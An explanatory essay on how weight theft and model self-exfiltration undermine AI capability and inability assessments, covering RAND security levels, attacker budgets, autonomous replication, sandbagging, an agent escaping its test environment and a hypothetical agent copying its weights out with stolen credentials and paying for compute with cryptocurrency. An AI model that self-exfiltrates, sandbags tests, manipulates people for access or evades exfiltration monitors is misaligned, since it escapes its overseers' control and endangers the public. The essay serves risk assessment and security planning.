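# Stolen and self-exfiltrated AI models: how a change of holder affects capability assessments

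## Misuse, autonomy, and the two ways a model leaves its developer

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into industrial control systems or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. The results depend on both the model and the resources testers give it, including computing power, money, software tools, expert help, time and internet access. These resources change when somebody else gains control of the model, which can happen against the developer's will in two ways. In *weight theft*, people outside the developer's authority obtain a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In *self-exfiltration*, the model copies its own weights to computers that its developer does not control. The *holder* is whoever controls a running copy, whether the developer, a thief or the model itself.

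In an invented example, a company spends six weeks testing whether its new model can take over an electricity grid's control systems. The testers give it a fixed budget of computing power, standard hacking tools and a replica of a grid operator's network. The model fails every attempt, and the company concludes that the model cannot carry out such an attack.

An intelligence service that steals the model has data centres and engineers who know grid equipment, may already have the target's network plans, and can keep trying for years. A criminal group with the same stolen file has fewer people and less hardware, and it wants a ransom soon. If the model instead copies itself out, it starts on whatever machine it managed to reach, with no staff or bank account, and has to pay for or steal any further computing time. However, nobody at the company is watching it or can switch it off, as they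 could during the tests. The file is identical in all three cases, but the company's conclusion might hold in one and fail in another.

### What goes with the weights and what stays behind

In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The trade outlet Forkast reported that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that the download is about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The stored weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips and computes the model's response to an input, a step called inference.

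The research organisation RAND (2024) wrote in a report on securing model weights that a thief who has the weights still needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the report's lead author, said a thief would also need some skill in machine learning, but judged all these requirements minor compared with the cost of producing the weights, an estimated $78 million in computing for GPT-4. Nevo's 2024 assessment assumed a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). An agent, a model connected to tools so that it can do long tasks by itself, may use millions of tokens, and a holder may want thousands of agents, so running costs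 deserve more attention now than they did in 2024.

Filters on inputs and outputs, abuse monitoring and the power to close accounts are separate from the weights, so a copy on someone else's hardware runs without them. A thief who copies the weights also copies the model's trained refusals, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small amount of data, can easily remove them. Nevo notes this, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn of it for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, lists two smaller models that OpenAI had released with no safeguards built to resist such tampering, while it kept the weights of its frontier models protected. Keeping those weights secret prevents unsupervised fine-tuning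 of the frontier models, and theft removes that protection.

A model that has exfiltrated itself keeps its trained refusals unless someone retrains it or it retrains itself. Those refusals are only limited reassurance, because if the model left against its developer's wishes, its training has already failed once.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

The company in the example has made an *inability claim*, which says that a specified model cannot do a specified task with specified resources. Developers use such claims in *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a specified setting. In everyday speech, people tend to leave out the resources and shorten "the model failed under these conditions" to "the model can't do it".

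A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or only because the testers did not bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out an ability through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides an early and well-documented example. It tested four agents, built from versions of GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks. When a model refused, a person edited its reply, for example from "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and let the run continue. One phishing test needed ten such edits, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions. The edits roughly approximated what a malicious holder could do by fine-tuning.

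The testers also supplied a cloud computing account for some tasks, and an email account and a debit card for the phishing. An escaped model would have to get these for itself, whereas a state could provide more than the testers did. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper bound on the risk from a model, since fine-tuning, better software around the model or purpose-built tools could produce a stronger agent from the same weights.

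### Who sets the goal and who supplies the means

Threat models of how an AI model could do great harm differ in who directs the model and who supplies its resources. In a *misuse threat model*, a person or organisation does both. In an *autonomy threat model*, the model acts without human direction and controls the resources itself.

Weight theft normally leads to misuse. A human remains in charge and supplies chips, staff and money, while the developer's safeguards are gone. A well-funded state that steals a model can therefore give it more of nearly everything the testers allowed for. Self-exfiltration normally leads to autonomy. The model again escapes the safeguards that sat outside its weights, but it also loses the human in charge and the developer's hardware, with no agreed replacement for either. It therefore lacks most of what the testers allowed for, though it gains time and freedom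 from monitoring.

Misuse does not always follow from theft, or autonomy from self-exfiltration. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's research on aligning very capable models, argued in a 2023 post that self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability; *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, on the forum LessWrong, reproduces long passages. Leike's rule of thumb was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once it runs elsewhere, the owners of those machines may not answer or cooperate, and copies are so easy to make that nobody could be sure of finding them all. But Leike allowed that a person inside or outside the company might order the model to copy itself out, which makes the escape an act of misuse. An escaped model might also guard its weights badly and be stolen, or sell its services to customers who misuse it. A thief could also let a stolen model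 act autonomously. A capability assessment depends on who commands the copy now, which cannot be inferred from how the weights left.

METR, under its earlier name ARC Evals, had by then named the set of abilities that a model on its own would need: "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the proposal to July 2023. As Kinniment and colleagues define it, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

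- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy has failed and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list, so that the threshold would also cover leaked or stolen weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar distinction in its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* classes moving weights to another server past security measures as "obtaining weights", separate from the tasks on obtaining resources, replicating onto other computers and persistence. A model might be able to steal its own weights but not to open a cloud account, or the reverse. Agents in 2023 completed only the easiest of METR's twelve tasks, a result now of historical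 interest.

### RAND's security levels

The usual measure of a developer's defences against theft is the scale in RAND's 2024 report, which grades them by the most capable operation they would probably stop.

| Level | Operations that the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and experienced hackers' untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals, of moderate effort or without a particular target |
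| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

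The scale also gives a developer some idea of who the next holder would be. At SL2, a company still has to worry about criminal groups. At SL4, it has shut most of them out, so a thief who succeeds is probably a state with the means to go far beyond the company's tests. Leike similarly argued that tighter security makes self-exfiltration harder, but that a model that still escapes will be more capable and so do more harm.

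The levels refer to human attackers, and a defence built against them may not stop a model. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has taken over an inference server, which has to hold the weights, and smuggles them out in small pieces hidden in ordinary replies. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model this way takes about a day if the servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. Their countermeasure recomputes replies on a trusted machine and looks for words that the genuine model would have been unlikely to produce, which lengthens the theft to more than 200 days. It offers no protection if the model writes out its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the genuine model would then be likely to produce those words.

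### Cases in which the weights stay where they are

News reports and company statements often describe events as theft or escape when the tested weights never left the developer. Whether the weights left matters for the developer's findings.

| Case | Which weights run | On whose computers | Who directs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The original's | The thief's, or rented ones | The thief |
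| Self-exfiltration | The original's | Any that the model can get | Normally the model |
| Distillation | A new model's | The imitator's | The imitator |
| Stolen account access | The original's | The developer's | The account thief |
| Agent outside its test environment | The original's | The developer's | The agent, in pursuit of an assigned task |

*Distillation* means training another model on the outputs of the first. RAND lists it among the attack routes, which is reasonable in a report about protecting a company's investment. But a finding that the original model is unable to do something does not extend to the distilled model, which has its own weights and was not tested. The distilled model may be less capable than the original in most respects and more capable in others, depending on what else went into its training.

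Someone with a stolen password or access key uses the original model, but through the developer's service. The filters and monitoring still apply, fine-tuning is limited to what the service offers, and the developer can close the account.

The remaining case, in which an agent escapes but its weights do not, is the easiest to mistake for self-exfiltration. An agent usually depends on several computers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *but have the weights left the server* lists three: an inference server that holds the weights and computes replies, a scaffold server that runs the agent's loop of thought and action, and an execution server that runs its commands. An agent can break out of the execution server and act across the internet while the weights stay on the inference server. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment while pursuing an assigned evaluation task.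 OpenAI could afterwards stop all inference with the research model chiefly responsible and lock down its weights. The LessWrong post demanded proof that no copy of the weights had got out. Several commenters thought it unlikely that one had, because they assumed that developers guard inference servers much more closely than test machines, but some of them agreed that OpenAI should have to prove it.

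Another commenter described a case in between. An agent could move its scaffold to a machine outside the developer's premises and run itself from there, reaching the model through stolen credentials or an account paid for with stolen money. The developer would still hold the weights and could cut the agent off, but only if someone identified the account it was using.

If a developer discovers that a test was too weak, it can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model while the weights stay on its own servers. It can't do any of these things to a copy that someone has stolen or that the model has exfiltrated. The company with the grid test therefore needs to know which of its findings would still hold under a new holder before anyone, or the model itself, copies the weights.

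## When a finding of inability carries over to a new holder

To tell whether a finding carries over to a new holder, the company has to state it more fully. "The model cannot take over a grid's control systems" becomes "model M cannot do task X with resources R", where R is a list of quantities such as chip-hours, months of specialist help and weeks of attempts. The finding then carries over to any holder who has no more of any item than R lists. This rule assumes that extra resources never reduce what a holder can get a model to do, so a model that fails with R must also fail with less. The assumption is reasonable because a holder can leave surplus chips or staff idle. The notation and the rule were devised for this explanation and are not an industry standard.

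Successes carry over in the opposite direction, because a model that does the task with R can also do it with more but might fail with less.

### Holders that nobody can rank

Holders often can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, which limits how many cases the rule can settle. A state may have fewer chips than the developer used in its tests but more time and specialists. An escaped model has few resources but is free from monitoring.

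The table below continues the invented example, with invented numbers. The company has now run a second test, in which the model had to guide the production of a toxin. "Time" is the number of months a holder can keep trying before somebody intervenes, so it reflects freedom from monitoring as well as patience.

| | Computing (thousand chip-hours a month) | Specialist help (person-months) | Laboratory (0 none, 1 basic, 2 advanced) | Time (months) |
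|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's grid test | 200 | 12 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Company's toxin test | 50 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| State | 120 | 300 | 2 | 36 |
| Criminal group | 20 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Escaped model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both findings carry over to the criminal group, because it has no more of any resource than the testers had. Neither finding carries over to the state, which has less computing power than the grid test used but 25 times as much specialist help and 24 times as much time. For the escaped model, the toxin finding carries over but the grid finding does not, solely because the model has five months to attack a grid and the testers allowed six weeks.

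The escaped model may still be unable to take over a grid, but the company has no test that settles the question. The rule is cautious because it compares the lists item by item, so a shortage of chips never offsets a surplus of time. To allow for such trade-offs, the company would have to measure how much ability each extra resource adds. It can, however, ignore items that a task doesn't use, such as the state's laboratory when the task is taking over a grid.

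Findings of inability under two sets of conditions also don't establish what the model could do under a third. Suppose the company repeats the grid test for the escaped model, with 10 thousand chip-hours a month for six months and no specialists, and the model fails again. The company now knows that the model fails with a lot of computing for a short time and with a little for a long time, but not what it could do with 20 thousand chip-hours a month for six months.

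Time matters partly because it allows repeated attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of success at each independent attempt, testers who make 50 attempts have about a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and may then record that the model can't do the task. A holder who can make 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of at least one success.

Monitoring can limit how many attempts a model makes to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy, considers a developer that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one making a serious attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the developer catches it with probability c, the chance of a success before a catch is s/(s + c). If s is 1% and c is 9%, that chance is 10%. For a copy that nobody monitors, c is zero, and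 success becomes practically certain given enough attempts. Clymer and colleagues add that real attempts are not independent, because a model that makes one without being caught may learn from it and do better at the next.

### Willingness and uplift

The rule compares resources, so it is only as reliable as the original finding. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model that refused to attack the replica grid did not try, and a thief can train it to stop refusing.

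Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to deal with. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks and treats sandbagging as less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. Sandbagging is very relevant to self-exfiltration, because a model that held back during the test could use its full ability as soon as it was out, with no new resources. The finding would have been wrong even for the developer's own resources, and comparing them with anyone else's would not reveal the mistake.

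Many findings concern *uplift*, the difference that a model makes to what a person can do, and the rule does not apply directly to these. The main example from Goemans and colleagues is the claim that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. An expert team can achieve more with the model than a novice can, but the team may gain less because it could already do most of the work without the model. More resources can therefore mean less uplift. To apply the rule, the developer has to assess what the holder and the model can achieve together.

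Goemans and colleagues advise developers to examine at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that cannot enable even these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Theft by a state weakens this reasoning. A model that can do only one very difficult step of an attack is useless to a novice, who needs help with every step, but a state's engineers may be able to do all the other steps and need the model only for that one.

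### Resources that depend on the model's own ability

A thief's chips and staff exist before the theft, so a developer can estimate them without knowing anything about the model. The stolen model may later earn money for the thief, but the thief doesn't depend on that income. An escaped model's resources beyond its first machine depend on how good it is at acquiring them.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, provide terms for this. They call the resources and opportunities that a system has for affecting the world its *affordances*, and they distinguish three kinds of capability:

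- *Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with any affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is.
- *Absolute capabilities* are what it could do given any affordances whatever, whether or not it could obtain them.

GPT-4, for example, might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability.

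A test with a fixed budget measures contextual capabilities. That is enough for a thief whose resources fall within the budget, but a claim about an escaped model has to cover its reachable capabilities. In the notation used above, the claim is "M cannot do X with any resources that it could obtain within time T, starting from R₀". To support it, a developer has to show that the model cannot obtain more than a certain amount of resources within T, and that it cannot do X with that amount. Showing the first requires another inability claim, about tasks such as earning money and renting servers.

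Small errors in that further claim can grow. Suppose an escaped model spends all its income on computing. If each month's computing earns enough to buy 10% more the next month, the 10 thousand chip-hours a month in the table would become nearly 100 thousand after two years. If it earns only enough to buy 10% less, the monthly total would fall to less than one thousand. These rates are also invented, but an evaluator whose estimate of the monthly return might be off by ten percentage points in either direction could not tell whether the model's computing would grow or shrink. Such a claim also needs an end date. In the table, even the toxin finding lapses if the escaped model survives for more than six months.

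A model may be able to gain affordances by manipulating or persuading people, as well as by spending money. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system that can interact with the world only by talking to researchers through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likewise advises developers to allow for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting further affordances. The zeros in the escaped model's row are therefore only starting values. If the model can persuade or pay a chemist to help, it gains specialist help and may also gain the use of a laboratory.

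In a hypothetical scenario from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, an agent at an AI company gets extra computing through requests that look legitimate. It then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside servers, and pays for more computing with cryptocurrency from accounts funded by bug bounties. A developer could rule out such a scenario in an assessment by showing that the model cannot do one of the necessary steps and has no way round it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) identifies two possible obstacles: a model acting on its own would have to exfiltrate or recreate its weights, and the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. If a model has already copied itself out, only the infrastructure and hardware requirements remain as obstacles.

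### Copies that change hands more than once

A stolen model may escape from the thief, or it may stay and come to direct the thief's chips, money and staff if the thief leaves more and more decisions to it. *Signals in the Noise* includes model theft among the ways a power-seeking agent might escape its developer's control. In such cases the misuse and autonomy threat models overlap, and a developer that has assessed each carefully can still miss the combination.

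Both findings carry over to the criminal group in the table, because it has little computing and wants its money within a month. But if the police arrested its members and overlooked the rented servers, the agent could keep running for half a year with the gang's 20,000 chip-hours a month. Neither of the company's two grid tests covered this combination. The agent would have more time than the original test allowed and more computing than the repeat test for an escaped model allowed.

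If a state's copy of a model comes to direct the state's resources, the resources are the same but the task has changed. Tests for misuse measure what people can do with a model's help. A model that directs people has to plan, delegate and check their work, and a team that fails with the model as its assistant might do better or worse with the model in charge. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes tests in which an agent works alone, but leaves threats from autonomous systems to future research.

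Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found a similar gap in Google DeepMind's safety framework. It treats misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as separate categories, and does not cover misuse and misalignment in combination. Clymer and colleagues do count combinations among the catastrophes a safety case must address, for example AI systems that, on their own initiative, help bad actors develop weapons of mass destruction.

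A transfer can change the model as well as its resources, because a thief can fine-tune the weights. For example, a state might train its copy on a secret collection of software vulnerabilities. If that copy then escaped, it would lose the state's engineers and data centres but keep much of what it had learned. The rule compares different resources for the same M, so the developer could not apply it to this altered model, however few resources the new holder had.

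### One test, several tests or a later test

A developer could test a model once, with the most resources that any plausible holder would have. Clymer and colleagues define inability similarly, as an AI system being unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. If the model cannot cause a catastrophe under those conditions, the conclusion still holds after theft or escape, whoever the new holder is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thieves do not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a developer, which is a reason to assume such a harsh setting.

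The obvious objections are cost and delay, because to match the state in the table, the company would have to pay for 25 person-years of specialist work and wait three years, by which time the model would be obsolete. The company also could not buy some of the state's resources. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may have better training data than any evaluator, such as a private database of vulnerabilities, and that governments may keep attack methods secret.

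Their remedy is to set the threshold for danger conservatively. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend a *margin of safety*, which a developer can demonstrate by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails even those, it would need a large gain in ability to become dangerous. A margin makes sense, but its proper size depends on how much the missing resources would add, which the evaluators could not test. A very weak model has margin to spare. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which was already far behind the leading models when they wrote. For a model that nearly succeeds, whether the finding of inability carries over depends on the size of the margin.

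If a model passes a single test run with all of a state's resources, the developer still doesn't know what a criminal group could do with it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, so developers will get this result more often as models improve. The test can also be dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues warn that bringing out dangerous abilities becomes riskier as systems become more capable, and for highly capable models, they want certified evaluators and a risk assessment beforehand.

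Separate tests for each holder avoid some of these problems. Goemans and colleagues build their template this way, with each risk model specifying a type of attacker, a method and a target. They also match the elicitation to the attacker. Modest effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for a sophisticated one the evaluators should continue until further work brings little improvement. Separate results are also more useful for choosing security measures. If a company finds that its model is dangerous in a state's hands but not in a criminal group's, it knows that SL3 security, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates, is not enough. Testing for an escaped model requires little computing power at first and no experts, but it takes a long time and the model needs some way to acquire more computing power.

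The weakness of this procedure is its list of holders. Every new type of attacker, method or target adds tests, and a copy that changes hands twice can end up with resources nobody listed. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly, and the same pressure could affect the choice of holders. They also suggest that the core challenge for safety cases may be that nobody can be sure they have identified all the relevant risks.

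The remaining option is to test the model again after a transfer. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances, and they mention theft and self-exfiltration as ways a system may spread without its developer intending it. A similar view comes from established safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) start from the standard definition of a safety case, which ties it to a given application in a given operating environment. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power maintain such a case from the start of development until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues criticise the work on AI safety cases, including the papers by Clymer and Goemans, for concentrating on the moment of deployment. A test after the transfer can use what the developer has learned about the actual thief and include agent software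 that did not exist at release.

But a later test may come too late to prevent harm. Clymer and colleagues propose two ways to deal with improvements in agent software after release. The developer can leave a margin of safety from the start, or it can follow the improvements and withdraw the model if they make it dangerous. They note that withdrawal requires secure weights, so after a theft the developer can rely only on the margin. It may not know that the theft has happened, or who is responsible. It also cannot test the thief's version of the model, only its own copy, perhaps fine-tuned as it guesses the thief might do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a milder form of this problem for businesses that rely on another company's model. The supplier may update the model at any time, so the business cannot freeze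 the version whose safety it has assessed. After a theft, the developer is worse off because nobody will announce the changes.

A test run after the model is stolen can still help people other than the developer. If it shows that the thief could now use the model to attack power grids, grid operators can prepare. The test has to be quick to be useful to them, and a developer can finish it sooner if it has already tested for several possible holders and only needs to fill a gap.

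### Rerunning the tests and re-examining the argument

The old test results remain true after a transfer, because the model did fail with the resources it had. But the company's conclusion may no longer follow from them, and checking this means going through the argument before running any new tests. In the example, the company has nothing to rerun if the criminal group steals the model. If the model escapes, the company needs to run a longer grid test with fewer resources. If the state steals it, both findings are in question again.

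A finding of inability can carry over to a new holder only if the company wrote down the assumptions behind it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the threat models are comprehensive and the elicitation was adequate. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, and that a developer that cannot justify them should have to stop development.

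Reviewing the argument can also reveal parts of a safety case that no longer hold once the model is stolen, whatever the tests showed. The template by Goemans and colleagues divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, for which developers can design tests, and novel ones, which are hard to foresee. For novel attacks, the developer instead promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when circumstances change, and take the model offline in an emergency. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy or take it offline, so the part of the case that covers novel attacks fails as soon as the model is stolen.

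Clymer and colleagues sketch a complete safety case that includes the claims that outsiders will not steal the weights and that all weights will stay on the developer's servers. The case treats the loss of the weights as an outcome to prevent and does not cover what happens afterwards. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber might be unable to steal it because he is in jail, or because he is an infant who could not steal it anywhere. Only an argument like the one about the infant still holds when someone else has the weights, and it is not always obvious which kind of argument a developer has made.

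According to the review by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, DeepMind argued in its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances). DeepMind's tests indicated that the model lacked top-level stealth or sufficient awareness. The argument depends on the holder's oversight as well as the model's inability. DeepMind reasoned that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would have to evade it to do so. A stolen or escaped copy outside Google would not be under that oversight and would not need to evade it, so the stealth results would offer no reassurance about that copy, even if they were correct.

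The reviewers doubted this premise even inside Google. They cite two disasters that required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of erroneous orders within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. An escaped copy would start without such access, so leaving the company would close this route to severe harm but remove oversight of other routes.

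Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the review. They could not tell whether "the model" included agent software, memory and tools, which Google staff would use it, or how long the safety case was meant to stay valid. Without these details nobody can write down R or T, which are needed to say which other holders the finding covers.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered an authorised change of holder. They imagined RobotCorp, a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write their software. They used DeepMind's safety case as a possible component of RobotCorp's own, and withdrew the inherited assumption about oversight as they developed the new case. They concluded that customers would benefit from safety cases for the general-purpose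 models they buy, but that developers do not currently make such cases available. A real RobotCorp could at least describe its own tools, staff and supervision, whereas a developer whose weights were stolen by an unknown thief has to estimate the thief's from outside.

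## Estimates of what a state or a criminal group adds to stolen weights

A developer that doesn't know who stole its weights can start from the size of the operation that the theft required. RAND sorts such operations into five categories of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and a system at a given security level should stop operations in the category with the same number. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting research methods, use the same definitions:

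| Category | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many state-backed groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 | 1 year | Up to $10 million |
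| OC5 | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

A major criminal group would normally operate at OC3, a lesser state at OC4, and a leading state at OC5 when the target matters enough. But the categories describe operations rather than the groups behind them, and the leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an OC4 theft doesn't indicate that a lesser state was responsible.

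The budgets also cover only the theft. A state that spends $10 million stealing a model may spend far more on using it, or very little. OC3 includes insiders because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, but a disgruntled employee has much less money and fewer helpers than a syndicate. Such an employee might not be able to run the model and might have to find a buyer.

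States are currently the more pressing concern. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, which leaves both exposed to technically advanced states.

### Chips and money for one copy

To run a model at normal speed, a holder needs enough accelerators (chips designed for AI computing) to keep all the weights in their fast memory. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 15 of them (2,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 14.2). Servers usually hold eight, so the holder would use two servers, with 16 accelerators in total. That leaves about 250 gigabytes for working data, such as the text of conversations in progress.

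At an assumed rental price of $3 per accelerator-hour, 16 accelerators cost about $420,000 a year (16 × $3 × 8,760 hours). At $6, they would cost about $840,000.

Thieves can go below this floor by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. Kimi K3's weights take up a little over half a byte per parameter. At that rate the illustrative model would shrink to 1.1 terabytes and just fit on eight accelerators, leaving almost no working memory. A January 2026 paper on compressing weights suggests that file size is a weaker barrier to theft than many people had assumed. But a holder who wants to run many long tasks at once needs more accelerators than the floor, because those tasks require more working memory.

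If thieves spent as much on running the model as RAND assumes they can spend on stealing it, an OC1 amateur could run one copy for 21 hours, an OC2 professional for nearly nine days, and an OC3 group for more than two years. The OC4 budget would pay for 23 copies for a year, and the OC5 budget for almost 2,400.

Most criminals are poorer than RAND's OC3 group. Trend Micro's *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business*, a security company's study of how cybercrime groups are organised, finds that most are small, with one to five members and yearly revenue under $500,000. Running one copy for a year would use up most or all of that income, but a month would cost only about $35,000. Medium-sized groups have 6 to 49 members and earn up to $50 million a year, while large ones have at least 50 members and earn more. Either could run a copy all year if they expected to profit from it.

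The cost of running one copy is trivial for a state. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and running one copy for a year would cost about 0.1% of the lower figure. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020.

### Matching a laboratory's output

Running one copy takes far less computing power than running enough copies to match a laboratory. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that companies commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. In a simple economic model, Epoch AI assumes that output grows in proportion to the computing power used to run the AI, so twice as many copies do twice as much work.

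Suppose a developer serves its model from 100,000 accelerators. At $3 an hour for each accelerator, a thief would have to pay about $2.6 billion a year to match that capacity, more than twice the budget RAND assigns to an OC5 theft. A criminal group with 16 accelerators would have less than one five-thousandth of the developer's capacity.

How much this shortage protects anyone depends on the task. A chemist who wants the model's advice on making a toxin needs only one conversation at a time, and 16 accelerators are ample for that. A thief who wants to search thousands of programs for vulnerabilities, or to make thousands of attempts at one difficult attack, can do more with every additional copy of the model. A developer can therefore cite a thief's lack of chips to support a finding about tasks that benefit from many copies, but hardly to support one about toxins.

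### How much computing a state could spare

The best public estimates of a state's computing power are for China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the processing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

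Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion and projects that its computing capacity will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The 7% figure compares whole data centres, so it is less reassuring than it may seem. Even if each copy of the illustrative model took 32 of the Huawei chips, to allow for their smaller memories, the site's 113,000 chips could hold about 3,500 copies. A state that wanted the model for intelligence work or planning attacks might never need that many. The gap matters much more if the state wants to offer the model to the public or use it to speed up its own AI research.

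Horinger is also only one site. The Russian trade outlet ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. Chinese customers use about 1 million of those remotely, in foreign data centres. On these figures, matching all of Colossus 2 would take about a quarter of China's available computing power. Most of that is presumably already in use, so the government would have to take chips from Chinese companies that are training and serving their own models. A leading state is therefore limited by how much of that work it would give up for a stolen model.

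*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects it still to have 11 times as much in 2028, even as Chinese production grows. A model's weights have to sit in this memory while it runs, so the shortage limits how many copies Huawei's chips can hold.

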